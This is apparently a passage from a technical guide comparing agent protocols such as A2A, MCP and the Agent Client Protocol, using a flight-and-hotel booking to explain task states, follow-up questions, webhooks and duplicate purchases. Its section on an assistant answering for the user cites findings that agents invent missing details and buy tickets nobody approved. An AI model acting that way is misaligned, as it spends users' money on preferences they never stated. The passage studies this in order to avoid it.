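| Canceled | terminal | the assistant called off the work in time |
| Rejected | terminal | the agent won't do it, perhaps because the airline doesn't fly to Lisbon |

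A task that takes some time normally goes from submitted to working. Corti's *Task lifecycle* lists the transitions its agents allow from there. A working task can complete, fail or pause for information or authentication, and a paused task returns to working once the client supplies what is missing. The client can cancel a task in any state that isn't terminal. An agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it finds that it can't or won't do it. An agent can also answer a simple request with a task that is already completed.

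The states show whether the agent is still working and whether the assistant has to do something, but they don't describe the booking itself. "Working" covers both an agent that is still searching and one that is charging the user's card. It would be reasonable to cancel the search, but risky to assume that the charge can be cancelled. "Failed" doesn't show whether the airline took any money, and there is no state for partial success, such as a ticket with no seat reserved. An agent can explain these details in the message attached to the status or in structured data, but the assistant then depends on a model's reading of the message or on a format that both companies have agreed on.

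Cancellation is the state users are most likely to misunderstand. If the assistant asks to cancel the flight task while the agent is still searching, the agent tries to stop but may not succeed. If the agent has already issued the ticket, it returns a `TaskNotCancelableError`. Canceling can stop a task but can't undo its result, so to get a refund, the assistant has to ask the flight agent in a new message, which normally starts a new task.

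### Why a finished task accepts no more messages

A task in a terminal state can't restart. When the user asks to come back on the 19th after the flight task is completed, the assistant sends a new message with the same context identifier and lists the old task as a reference. The flight agent replies with a new task or a message.

The A2A Protocol project's guide to the life of a task justifies this rule mainly by the need for stable references, and says the rule gives "a clean mapping of inputs to outputs". Suppose the assistant told the hotel agent to match the dates of the flight in a certain task. If the flight agent could reopen that task and change the dates, the same reference could mean May 18 one day and May 19 the next. An earlier edition of the guide adds that if tasks could be restarted, a program would have to point to a range of messages within a task to identify one piece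 of work. The rule also spares developers from deciding, for each follow-up, whether to reopen an old task or create a new one.

The client has to do some extra bookkeeping as a result. "Add a bag" belongs to the existing task until the ticket is issued and needs a new task after that. The assistant can't always tell whether the ticket will be issued before its message arrives, so its program has to handle the error by resending the request with only the context. The protocol also doesn't mark the second task as a replacement for the first, so both remain on record as completed, one with a return on the 18th and one with a return on the 19th.

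A2A deliberately leaves the client to decide which result is current. The remote agent should give a revised output the same name as the original but a new identifier, so the client can recognize them as versions of the same output. The client keeps the version history because it accepts or rejects revisions. If the flight agent proposes an itinerary for the 19th that costs $140 more and the user declines, the older itinerary remains current, even though the new one has a later timestamp.

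Later events can also make a completed task's result out of date. If the airline changes the return flight to 6 am after the trip has been booked for two weeks, the task's status is still "completed" because the booking work was done. The flight agent does not have to keep notification settings after the task ends, so the assistant may learn of the change only by asking. A cautious assistant would check the booking again shortly before the trip.

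### Results belong in artifacts

Under the A2A specification, the flight agent should put the booking reference, QX7R2M, in an artifact rather than in the message attached to the task's final status, because messages are an unreliable way to deliver information the client must have. The agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and the history may omit messages sent before the task existed. A client that loses its connection to a stream of updates may also permanently miss some of them. Artifacts are part of the task, so the client can retrieve them with it later.

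Developers don't always follow this advice. MuleSoft's *Using A2A Protocol in Agent Networks* includes a sample exchange in which the caller asks a broker for an order number that it gave earlier. The broker answers in the status message of a completed task. The specification permits this because the rule is a "should". Losing the answer would do little harm here, far less than losing a booking reference.

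An agent leaves even less of a record when it replies without creating a task. The project's guide distinguishes agents that always reply with messages, agents that always create tasks, and agents that use messages to agree on the job before creating a task for it. Suppose the flight agent is of the last type and quotes a fare of $580 in a message before the user decides. The quote has a message identifier and a context identifier but no task identifier, so the assistant can't retrieve it from a task later and should save the price if it matters.

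### The trip with its identifiers

In the example below, the assistant has the hotel agent look for rooms early, so both remote agents have questions at the same time.

| What the assistant sends | Context | Task | What the remote agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `msg-1` to the flight agent: the request for flights | none | none | creates `ctx-F` and `task-F1`, then asks about bags |
| `msg-2` to the hotel agent: the request for rooms | none | none | creates `ctx-H` and `task-H1`, then asks about guests |
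| `msg-3` to the flight agent: one checked bag | `ctx-F` | `task-F1` | issues the ticket, completes `task-F1` and attaches the itinerary |
| `msg-4` to the hotel agent: one guest, arriving May 15 | `ctx-H` | `task-H1` | looks for a room |
| `msg-5` to the flight agent: return on May 19 | `ctx-F` | none, but refers to `task-F1` | creates `task-F2`, changes the ticket and attaches a new itinerary |
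| `msg-6` to the hotel agent: leave on May 19 | `ctx-H` | `task-H1` | adds a night and completes `task-H1` |

When the user changes the date, the assistant has to start a new task with the flight company, because the original one is finished. The hotel company's task is still in progress, so the assistant has to add the change to it. The hotel agent may refuse new messages while it works, in which case the assistant has to cancel the task or wait for it to finish.

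No identifier in the table covers the user's whole conversation. The flight agent created `ctx-F` without information about the hotel, and the hotel agent created `ctx-H` without information about the flight. The assistant has its own label for the chat with the user and must keep a table linking that label to `ctx-F`, `ctx-H` and the tasks under each.

MuleSoft's broker does this automatically. When a broker passes work to a second broker, the second creates its own identifiers, and the first stores a link between those identifiers and the ones it gave its client. The client never receives the second broker's identifiers. On later turns, the first broker looks up the link and continues the same conversation with each agent it called before. In the chain of five routers described earlier, every company would hold one such link, and nobody could trace the user's chat to the airline's booking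 without help from all the companies in between.

The assistant could try to avoid the table by proposing a single context identifier to both remote agents. This works only if both accept it, and the hotel company might not. Even if both did, the identifier wouldn't give either agent access to the other's tasks. It would also let the two companies match their records about the same user, which the user may not want.

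A context identifier also doesn't guarantee that the remote agent will remember anything. Agents may delete old conversations, and they should document when they do so. MuleSoft's broker keeps a conversation for 24 hours by default and 30 days at most, and it retains only the latest 200 or so messages. It stores the two sides' messages but not tool calls or their results. Suppose the flight company used this broker with the default setting. If the user booked on Monday and asked for a change on Wednesday, the identifier would no longer retrieve the conversation, and the assistant would have to include the booking details in its request.

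### If the assistant loses its table

Suppose the assistant's database fails just after `msg-4`, losing the links but not the chat. The flight company has sold a ticket, and the hotel agent is still looking for a room. The remote agents still have their records, but the assistant no longer has the identifiers it needs to request them.

Starting over is dangerous because a new request without identifiers looks to the flight agent like a new conversation, and the agent may well sell the user a second ticket. The hotel agent may likewise find a room for each request. Before sending anything that could cost money, the assistant should check what already exists.

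Version 1.0 has an operation for this, `ListTasks`. The assistant calls it on each remote agent, which returns the tasks the assistant has permission to see, with the most recently updated first. The assistant can filter them by context, status and time of the last update. Each call returns up to 50 tasks by default and 100 at most, so an assistant that had 2,000 tasks with the flight company in the last day would need at least 20 calls to list them. The list leaves out artifacts unless the assistant asks for them, so a developer could mistake a finished booking for one without a result.

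According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 0.3 already had a way to list tasks over gRPC and plain HTTP, but not over JSON-RPC. So the Agentic AI Foundation slightly overstates the problem when it writes that a client that lost its task identifiers before version 1.0 "had lost the work".

A list from each company recovers the identifiers, the states and, on request, the artifacts. The assistant would find the completed flight task with its itinerary and the hotel task in progress. Several things are harder to get back:

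- Which user a task belongs to. If the assistant's maker logs in with one company account, the list may contain every customer's bookings, and the operation has no filter for the user.
- Which flight goes with which hotel. Neither company has recorded the connection, so the assistant has to match dates and names.
- Anything the agents discussed without a task, such as the quote for $580.
- The parts of the goal that the assistant never forwarded. The 9 am rule is recoverable only from the chat.

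To make recovery easier, the assistant could put a reference to the user's chat in the metadata field of every A2A message it sends. After a failure, it could look for these references in each task's history. This isn't guaranteed to work, because the agent decides which messages the history contains, so a backup of the table is still the better protection.

An empty list also doesn't prove that there are no tasks. MuleSoft's broker must identify the caller before it can assign a task to an owner. If an administrator applies two of its login policies in the wrong order, the broker creates tasks without owners and returns no error. A later call to `ListTasks` then returns nothing, which an assistant could misread as "no bookings". Some agents don't support listing tasks at all, including those that use LangChain's interface, which only supports sending messages, streaming and retrieving a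 single task.

If the agent returns a `TaskNotFoundError` for a task identifier the assistant still has, the identifier may be wrong, the agent may have deleted the task, or the task may belong to another client. Agents should not reveal which, since an outsider could then learn which tasks exist. The assistant therefore can't conclude from the error that the flight agent never made the booking.

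### Where other designs keep the state

In A2A, the remote agent holds the record of the work, and the client holds the links between conversations. Other designs divide the state differently.

| Design | Who creates the label | What the label covers | Who holds the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQML | the agent that asks | a question and its reply | each agent, in its own records |
| FIPA Agent Communication Language | the agent that starts the conversation | one conversation | each agent, in its own records |
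| A2A | normally the remote agent | one conversation with that agent, and each task in it | the remote agent for tasks, the client for the links |
| Agent Client Protocol | the coding agent | a session between a user and the agent | the coding agent |
| MCP since July 2026 | nobody | nothing beyond a single request | the client, or the server's own database |
| MCP with the Tasks extension | the server | one long-running request | the server |

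KQML's labels connect a reply to a question. The assistant would send "ask" with `reply-with` set to, say, `q1`, and the flight agent would reply with "tell" and `in-reply-to` set to `q1`. This is enough to match the answer "just one" to the question about bags. But KQML has no standard field for the conversation as a whole, so each agent has to work out which questions belong together.

The FIPA language keeps both of these fields and adds a conversation identifier. FIPA also published interaction protocols, which are fixed patterns of messages. In the request pattern, the agent that receives the request either refuses or agrees, and if it agrees, it later reports a result or a failure. These replies resemble A2A's rejected, working, completed and failed states, but no shared object records them, so each agent infers the current state from the messages it has sent and received. The agent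 that starts a pattern must create the conversation identifier, and every reply must repeat it.

This makes the assistant's table easier to protect, because the assistant creates the labels and can save them before it contacts anyone. In an auction under the Contract Net protocol, it could use one identifier for all the flight agents that bid. But there is no task to look up after a failure. If the assistant lost its log, it would have to ask the flight agent what they had agreed and rely on that agent having kept its own log.

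The Agent Client Protocol has a simpler problem because it usually connects only two programs, the code editor and the coding agent. The editor asks the agent to open a session, and the agent returns a single identifier that accompanies every later prompt in the conversation. The agent keeps the history, and agents that support reloading can send it back to an editor that has restarted. The protocol's documentation, including *Prompt Lifecycle*, treats version 1 as current and version 2 as a preview, and version 1 already has operations for listing and deleting sessions. The basic unit is a turn, in which the user writes a prompt and the agent works until it stops. This suits a programmer watching the screen, but it would suit the Lisbon trip less well because the assistant needs to follow two jobs that pause and finish at different times.

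MCP has moved in the other direction. A client and a server used to begin with a handshake and could then continue in a session. Sessions caused trouble for companies that ran many copies of a server, because later requests had to reach the copy that held the session. Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes the revision of July 28, 2026, which makes the protocol stateless and replaces the handshake with direct discovery of what a server offers. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, calls the revision the protocol's biggest update since its launch.

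Even when the protocol is stateless, the flight company's systems still have to remember who holds which seat. If a fare search produces 200 results, the server can return a search number as ordinary data, and the assistant includes that number when it requests the next page. Any copy of the server can then answer, provided all the copies share a database. MuleSoft solves the same problem while keeping conversations in the protocol. Its brokers share one memory, so any copy can handle a message.

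Statelessness doesn't help with a tool that takes an hour. By default, an MCP client waits for the server to respond, which is fine for a database query but impractical for converting a video. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* describes an addition to the July specification that lets a client check on a call at intervals, answer the server's questions and cancel the work. The server has to keep a record of the call, and the client has to keep the call's identifier. In 2025, Sander and colleagues classified MCP as a protocol without a persistent unit of work. That is no longer true when both sides support the extension, though a client can't assume that every server does.

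The extension makes MCP more like A2A for a single job. The flight company could offer its booking as an MCP tool, and the assistant could follow the booking for hours. The two protocols still differ when the user asks to come back on the 19th. In A2A, the new task shares a context with the old one, and the flight agent can use that context to find the original booking. In MCP, the change is a separate call, so the assistant has to supply the booking reference as an argument.

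## Follow-up questions: how an agent asks for more and gets the answer

A follow-up question is a message in which an agent asks for information it needs before it can continue with a request. For example, if an assistant leaves the booking reference out of a request to a flight agent, the flight agent will probably ask for it. The flight agent also sends other kinds of message, and the assistant should react differently to each.

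| The flight agent's message | Kind | A2A task state | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How many bags?" | follow-up question | input required | supply a fact |
| "Still comparing fares" | progress report | working | nothing |
| "We don't fly to Lisbon" | refusal | rejected | try another agent |
| "May I charge $580 to the card?" | request for permission | auth required | get approval from somebody entitled to give it |

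Follow-up questions and requests for permission are the easiest message types to confuse. Anyone who knows the number of bags can answer a question about it, but only someone with authority over the payment card can approve a booking. If an agent marks "Shall I book the 11 am?" as an ordinary question, the assistant may answer it without asking the user.

Under the A2A Protocol specification, a task waiting for input needs a new message from the client before it can continue. A login or approval normally reaches the remote agent by another route, such as a web page, and the agent may then continue without a new message.

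### The exchange in A2A

The specification illustrates the mechanism with a flight booking:

1. The client sends `msg-1`, "Book me a flight", without a task identifier.
2. The agent creates a task, sets its state to input required and puts a question in the status message: "I need more details. Where would you like to fly from and to?"
3. The client sends `msg-2`, "From San Francisco to New York", with the task's identifier.

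The example ends there, although the agent still has no date and would presumably have to pause again.

A2A's default call returns when the task finishes or pauses, so the client may get either a result, such as a ticket, or a question. The client's code has to check the task's state, or it may show the user the question as if it were the result. The question is part of the task's current status, so a client that loses its connection can fetch the task and read the question there.

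AG2, a framework for building agents, handles most of this for the developer. When a remote task pauses, the client calls a function the developer wrote and sends back the result. The function might show the question to a person or look up the answer in a database. The developer can limit how long the client waits.

In A2A, a reply identifies the paused task but not the individual question. If the flight agent asks about bags and seats in one status message and the user replies "one, please", the agent has to work out that "one" means bags. If an agent asks for clarification before it creates a task, the reply can carry only a context identifier, which narrows down the question even less.

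### Forms in MCP and the Agent Client Protocol

MCP calls its version of this mechanism elicitation. Before July 2026, an MCP server sent its own request to the client while the original call was still running. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the replacement. If the flight company offers its booking as an MCP tool and needs more information, its server ends the call with a result marked `input_required`. The result contains one or more questions, each under a key that the server chose, such as `bags`. The assistant collects the answers and repeats the call, with each answer under the same key as its question.

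The server can also include a `requestState` string, which the client must return unchanged. This string can hold everything the server needs to resume, so the server doesn't have to store anything between calls. If an answer is missing, the server should ask for it again instead of returning an error.

The questions can appear in a short form with text, number and yes-or-no fields and lists of choices. According to Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), a server must not use a form to request passwords or payment details. It must instead send the user to a web page, where the assistant can't read what they type. The user can accept the request, decline it, or dismiss it without choosing either. The client must show which server is asking and let the user edit their answers to a form before sending them.

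The Agent Client Protocol uses nearly the same forms as MCP but sends them differently. In the protocol's *Elicitation*, a coding agent asks how to approach a refactoring, offering the choices "conservative", "balanced" and "aggressive". The agent sends the question straight to the code editor as a numbered request, and the editor's response has the same number. This works well over an open connection between two programs. MCP's method doesn't need the connection to stay open, which suits its stateless design.

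| | A2A | MCP since July 2026 | Agent Client Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the question arrives | in the status of a paused task | as the result of a call | as a request from the agent |
| Standard format | text or data, with no standard form | form or web link | form or web link |
| What links the answer to it | the task identifier | the question's key | the request's number |
| Standard way to say no | none, short of canceling the task | decline or dismiss | decline or dismiss |

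### A question that passes through three agents

Suppose the assistant uses a travel platform, whose agent books through an airline's agent. The airline's agent finds a cheap connection through Madrid with 50 minutes between flights and needs to find out whether that is acceptable.

1. The airline's agent pauses `task-A` and returns the question to the platform.
2. The platform checks whether the assistant's request already contains the answer. It doesn't, so the platform pauses its own task, `task-P`, and puts the question in the status message.
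3. The assistant checks the chat, finds nothing about connections and asks the user.
4. The user types "yes". The assistant sends that to the platform with the identifier `task-P`.
5. The platform looks up which airline task belongs to `task-P` and sends the answer on with the identifier `task-A`.

Step 5 relies on a stored link like the ones MuleSoft's broker keeps. If the platform loses that link, the assistant can't deliver the answer itself, because it never received the identifier `task-A`.

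Each agent in the chain may also reword the question. If the platform's version is "Is a short connection all right?", the user may say yes with 90 minutes in mind, and the airline will receive a yes to a 50-minute connection. Forwarding the question word for word avoids this, just as forwarding a subagent's reply unchanged helped in Fu-Hinthorn's experiment. Waiting times are harder to fix, because the airline may hold the fare for 20 minutes while neither company's agent can tell whether the user is available to answer.

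### "The first one"

Now suppose the user hasn't decided how long to stay. The flight agent asks, "The 7 am or the 11 am flight?" The hotel agent asks, "Two nights or three?" The assistant shows both questions, and the user types, "The first one."

The user's reply could mean the 7 am flight, two nights, or both. Each question reached the assistant with its own task identifier, but the reply came through an ordinary chat box and has no identifier. The assistant has to add one, and the protocol can't detect a wrong choice because both identifiers are valid.

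Agarwal's *Demystifying Tasks vs Messages*, a post on Google's developer forum, uses a similar case to argue for tasks. A user booking a flight and a hotel writes "Book it for the 19th of this month", and a task identifier in the message shows which booking they mean. Two readers asked how the user's message would get that identifier. Agarwal suggested letting the user tag a task, quote the message they are answering, or continue each task in its own thread, all of which are features of the app rather than of A2A.

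The assistant's maker has several other options:

- **Ask one question at a time.** The assistant holds the hotel question until the user has chosen a flight. A short reply then almost certainly belongs to the only open question. The hotel task stays paused for longer, though, and the room may go to somebody else.
- **Use buttons or forms.** Each button carries the identifier of its task, so a click is unambiguous. Buttons don't help with voice, and they offer no way to say "Is there anything around noon?" A2A questions also often arrive as plain text, from which the assistant's model has to extract the choices.
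- **Let a model assign the reply.** The model reads the chat and returns a task identifier or "unclear", and ordinary code checks that the task is really waiting. This handles free text and can use earlier information. If the user has said they can't fly before 9 am, "the first one" probably means two nights. But the user may have forgotten the rule or dropped it for a cheaper fare.
- **Ask for confirmation.** The assistant replies, "The 7 am flight and two nights, is that right?" This costs one more message and catches most mistakes, as long as the user reads it.

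A sensible design for this trip would combine these approaches by showing buttons, having a model interpret anything the user types instead, and confirming before spending money. If the user meant both tasks, the assistant has to send two messages, because an A2A message can continue only one task.

### When the assistant answers for the user

Many questions never need to reach the user. The argument for letting the assistant answer them has four premises:

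1. The assistant often has the answer already.
2. Every interruption costs the user time and attention.
3. The assistant can distinguish what it knows from what it is guessing.
4. Somebody can correct a wrong answer before it does much harm.

The first two are plausible. If the user has already typed "one checked bag", asking again is annoying, and if the flights are booked, the agent can calculate the number of nights. But compaction may have removed the relevant part of the chat.

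The third premise is the weakest. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reports two findings against it. On NoisyToolBench, a benchmark of unclear instructions, agents tended to make up missing details instead of asking for them. On ClarifyMT-Bench, ten language models asked too few questions, and this got worse as conversations grew longer.

The fourth premise depends on the booking, and A2A makes errors harder to notice. Every message from a client to a remote agent has the role "user". Google Cloud's reference defines this role to mean only that the client sent the message to the server. If the assistant writes "an aisle seat, please", the flight agent can't tell whether a person asked for one.

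Opponents argue from the same facts. If the user never expressed a preference, no record contains it, so the assistant can only infer it. The flight agent then treats the inference as the user's wish and buys a ticket that nobody approved, and the user sees only the finished booking.

This argument is strong against invented preferences but doesn't apply to facts the user has stated. A reasonable rule is that the assistant may answer when it can point to the user's own words or calculate the answer from them, and should tell the user what it answered. MCP is stricter about forms. It requires that users can review their answers, so a client can't fill in a form silently. But a hurried user may still accept a form's default values unread, in which case the flight company has invented the preference.

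### The cost of asking and the cost of being wrong

Whether to ask depends on how likely the assistant is to be right and how much a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that its best guess is right, *c* the cost of asking and *L* the loss from a wrong action. Acting without asking costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking costs *c*. The assistant should therefore ask when

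*p* < 1 − *c*/*L*

If asking has a penalty of 1 and a wrong action has a penalty of 10, the assistant should ask unless it is at least 90% sure. A mistake with a nonrefundable ticket might have a penalty of 100, which raises the threshold to 99%. A mistaken fare search might have a penalty of 0.5, less than that of asking, so the assistant should just search. By the same calculation, a model that is 80% sure of its interpretation of "the first one" should confirm it if a mistake has a penalty of 10.

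The formula holds only if the user's answer is always right. If answers are right only 97% of the time, the threshold falls to 87%, because asking no longer removes all the risk. The assistant's estimate of *p* must also be accurate. An assistant that estimates *p* at 95% but is right 70% of the time will act without asking, at an average cost of 3, when asking would have cost 1.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) extends this to choices with many options. A language model estimates the probability of each thing the user might want, and the method uses these estimates to calculate the expected result of the best action now. It then calculates the expected result of the best action after each possible answer to a question. The difference is the question's value, and the agent asks the most valuable question if that value outweighs the burden of asking. Unlike a fixed confidence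 threshold, this method gives a question no value if every answer leads to the same booking, however uncertain the agent is about the answer.

In one test, the agent saw five of a user's earlier flight choices and had to predict which of three new flights the user would prefer, with the option of asking questions first. Across four kinds of task and several penalties for asking, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The two models tested, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old. The method also considers only one question ahead, so it can miss facts that matter only in combination.

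The user must also be able to answer the question. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of programming tasks, pairs this condition with relevance. A traveler, for example, can choose between a refundable and a nonrefundable ticket, but probably not between fare codes K and L.

### Whether agents ask when they should

Some benchmarks score the questions themselves. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines the share of an agent's questions that are relevant with the share of the task's obstacles that they resolve. An agent that resolves both of two obstacles with four questions, two of them relevant, scores 0.67. If it asks 50 questions and still only two are relevant, it scores 0.08. The score falls as an agent asks more irrelevant questions, but a missing seat preference counts as much as a missing passport name.

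In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to incomplete instructions. They wrote seven versions of each of 48 computer tasks: one complete, and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that manage a model's context and tools, for a total of 20,160 runs. In three of the harnesses, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of the incomplete versions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 26.6%. How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model.

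| Missing from the instructions | Task completed | Completed within the rules | Estimate if questions had been answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 77.0% | 76.5% | not applicable |
| goal | 13.8% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| context | 21.0% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody answered the agents' questions during the experiment, so for the last column Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked something with the same system's average result on the complete instructions. This is generous, since one question rarely recovers everything. Even so, asking would hardly have helped with missing constraints, because agents seldom asked about them. The score of zero is harsh, since nobody had told the agents the rules they broke. But users do leave out rules like the 9 am limit, and an assistant could ask, "Are there any times you can't fly?"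 before booking anything.

An agent that asks more questions doesn't necessarily ask the right ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and hid some of the facts. The models could question a simulated operator who knew the hidden facts. Optimization software calculated which facts changed the best plan, and most of these had a "twin", a similar-sounding fact that changed nothing. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline doesn't.

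When the models had all the facts, their plans were unworkable on 5% to 28% of tasks. When they had to ask for facts, their first plans were unworkable on 58% (GPT-6.1 Sol) to 98% of tasks. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they barely favored the useful ones. These ranges leave out GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions. On the larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task and still found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

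The test is harder than ordinary conversation in one respect. The operator answered only questions about specific objects and ignored general ones such as "any other constraints?", which a traveler would usually answer. But real people are less helpful than simulated ones in another respect. Tang and colleagues also recorded 79 sessions in which 19 people played the operator. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary simulated operator. Many users will likewise say "No, not that one" without giving a reason, so the assistant has to ask a second question.

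Training agents to ask for clarification may work better than prompting them to. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models that were only prompted to clarify either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Their training method rewards a question when the user's reply makes the correct answer more probable, and separately rewards asking only when a request is ambiguous. An agent trained with another method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked about 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, vague and clear. These scores are based on which requests are labeled ambiguous and ignore how serious a mistake would be, so an agent could score well without being more careful about buying a nonrefundable ticket than about searching for fares.

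## Delivery and consistency: keeping every copy of the conversation in agreement

Delivery means an update from one program arrives at another. Consistency means the user's screen, the assistant's records and the remote agent's records agree about what has happened.

Delivery and consistency can fail independently. Suppose the flight agent moves the return flight from May 18 to May 19 and notifies the assistant's server, which saves the new date. The user's phone lost its signal a minute earlier and still shows the 18th, so the user may order a taxi for the wrong day. The assistant can also miss every notice about the change and still end up with the right date, because the flight agent keeps the task's status and artifacts and the assistant can request them later.

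A2A offers fairly weak delivery guarantees and relies heavily on clients being able to read a task again if they miss something. That works only if the record still exists and the client has its identifier. The airline's reservation system holds another copy, which determines who boards the plane, and A2A doesn't cover it.

### Four ways to get an answer

In a blocking call, the assistant sends a message and waits for a reply containing the answer. This is the simplest method and suits a five-second fare search. In polling, the assistant gets a task identifier at once and then calls `GetTask` at intervals. In streaming, one connection stays open while the agent sends events through it. With a webhook, the assistant registers a web address, and the agent sends each update there as a separate request. The assistant doesn't have to hold a connection open, but it needs a server that the flight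 company can reach over the internet.

Ghumare compares the cost of the methods for a 20-minute booking that has four events, which occur at the start, one second later, 60% of the way through and at the end.

| Method | Requests after the first message | Average delay in learning of a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking call | none | almost none | the connection has to last 20 minutes |
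| Polling every 10 seconds | 120 | 5 seconds | nearly all the requests bring no news |
| Polling every minute | 20 | 30 seconds | slower |
| Stream | none | almost none | the connection may drop |
| Webhook | about 4, from the flight agent | almost none | notices can go missing or arrive twice |

Polling every 10 seconds for 1,200 seconds takes 120 requests. A change is equally likely to happen at any moment between two polls, so the assistant learns of it about 5 seconds late on average. At most three of the 120 replies contain a new event, because the first event comes back with the original message. An assistant with 10,000 such bookings in progress would send 1,000 requests per second, and halving the delay would double that number.

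Few travelers need that speed. If the flight agent pauses to ask about bags and holds the fare for 20 minutes, a 30-second delay uses only 2.5% of that time. Polling once a minute is fine for this trip, and it works from behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

The A2A Protocol specification contradicts itself about whether sending a message blocks by default. Its description of the operation requires an immediate return, but a later passage requires the agent to wait until the task finishes or pauses unless the client sets `returnImmediately` to true. The second rule is almost certainly the intended one. According to Google Cloud's reference, the setting makes the operation return right after it creates the task, which would be pointless if every send already did so.

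Some servers ignore the client's `returnImmediately` setting. Mezmo, which sells software-monitoring tools, documents one that returns immediately on every send. A client that expects to wait would receive an unfinished task, so the assistant should set `returnImmediately` itself and check the task's state in every reply. An agent that returns early must also save the task first, or the assistant's first `GetTask` may arrive before the record exists.

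### Security rules for webhooks

A webhook makes the flight company's server send requests to an address that an outsider chose. A malicious client could use this for server-side request forgery by registering an address inside the company's own network, such as an administration page that accepts any request from within that network. A client could also start thousands of tasks and register a stranger's website for all of them, flooding that site with traffic from the flight company.

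Anyone who learns the assistant's webhook address could send it a fake notice that the booking is complete or a fake request for the user's passport number.

| Rule | Who follows it | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Check an address before sending to it, and refuse private network addresses | flight agent | keeps requests away from internal systems and strangers' sites |
| Include the credentials the client supplied | flight agent | lets the assistant recognize genuine notices |
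| Give up on a request after 10 to 30 seconds | flight agent | stops a slow receiver from tying up the server |
| Verify the credentials, with a separate token for each registration | assistant | limits the damage from a leaked token to one task |
| Check that the notice concerns a task the assistant expects | assistant | filters out notices about unknown tasks |
| Reply with a success code | assistant | confirms that the notice arrived |

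For the first rule, *Streaming and Asynchronous Operations for Long-Running Tasks*, a page of A2A documentation, suggests that agents keep a list of trusted domains or verify that the client owns the address. The server also has to check the IP address that the domain name leads to, because an ordinary-looking name can point to a private machine.

### What A2A promises

Version 1.0 gives firm guarantees in some situations and almost none in others.

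| Situation | What the client can expect |
|---|---|
| Several events in one stream | they arrive in the order the agent generated them |
| Two streams for the same task | both carry the same events in the same order |
| Reconnecting to a task in progress | the stream begins with the task's current state, but status messages sent in the meantime may be lost |
| A webhook notice | the agent tries at least once, may send it twice, and may stop after repeated failures |
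| Reading a task again | no effect on the task |
| Canceling a task again | the same effect as canceling it once |
| Sending a message again | the agent may do the work again |

A2A requires only one attempt to deliver a webhook notice and leaves further attempts to the agent. This is easy to confuse with "at-least-once delivery", which usually means that a system keeps trying until the receiver confirms. Under A2A's rule, a notice can be lost while the assistant's server restarts. As a safeguard, the assistant can use the webhook for speed and also poll every five minutes, which adds only four requests over a 20-minute booking.

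Webhook notices can also arrive out of order, because each is a separate request. If the notice for "working" fails and the agent retries it a minute later, it may arrive after the notice for "completed". An assistant that copied the last notice it received would then show a finished booking as unfinished. The best approach is to treat a notice as a hint that something changed and call `GetTask` for the current state, so that neither the order of notices nor duplicates matter.

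A client can also miss changes made after its last read of a task but before it starts receiving updates. Subscribing to a stream avoids this because the first event is the task's current state. A webhook registered partway through a task has no such first event, so the client should either include the registration in its first message or read the task once after registering. A client also can't subscribe to a task that finished while it was disconnected, so it has to read the task with `GetTask`.

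None of these rules orders events between companies. The flight agent's and hotel agent's streams are unrelated, and the two companies' clocks may differ. If both tasks change at about the same time, the assistant can't rely on timestamps to tell which changed first.

### A retry that buys a second ticket

A lost reply can cost the user real money even when every program follows the protocol:

1. The assistant sends `msg-1`, asking the flight agent to buy the ticket, and waits for the answer.
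2. The flight agent starts work. After 60 seconds, a gateway between the two companies closes the connection.
3. The flight agent continues and buys the ticket.
4. The assistant's program treats the time-out as a failure and sends the request again.
5. The flight agent receives a message with no task identifier, creates another task and buys another ticket.

The time-out showed only that no reply had arrived. Asking for an immediate return makes a missing reply less likely, because the connection has to stay open for a second instead of 20 minutes, but the short reply can also get lost.

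The remedy is to use the message identifier, which the assistant creates and can save before sending anything. If the assistant resends the message with the same identifier, the flight agent can look up the identifier and return the first task. A2A allows agents to do this but doesn't require it, and an Agent Card has no standard field for stating that an agent does. The assistant's maker would have to check the flight company's documentation or put the requirement in the contract.

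The client can easily defeat the check by giving a retry a new identifier. Ghumare's sample client generates a random identifier when it builds a message, which is correct for a new message, but if a developer puts that code inside the retry loop, every attempt looks like a new request. The same thing happens if the program passes the time-out to the assistant's language model and the model makes the request again. Ordinary code should therefore handle retries before reporting the problem to the model.

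The flight agent also has to save the identifier in the same database step that creates the task. If it saves the identifier only after buying the ticket, a crash between the two leaves no record of the purchase. If two copies of its server receive the two attempts at the same moment, each may look up the identifier and find nothing, so the database must reject a second record with the same identifier.

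When an agent doesn't recognize duplicate messages, the assistant can call `ListTasks` before it resends. If the first task is on the list, the message arrived and the assistant doesn't need to resend it. If it isn't, the message may still be on its way, and if the task is to buy a nonrefundable ticket, the assistant should tell the user that the outcome is uncertain.

### Canceling just as the booking completes

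Suppose the user taps "Cancel" while the flight agent is paying the airline. The assistant's cancellation and the airline's confirmation cross in transit. If the app shows "Canceled" as soon as the user taps, the user may buy a different ticket and end up with two.

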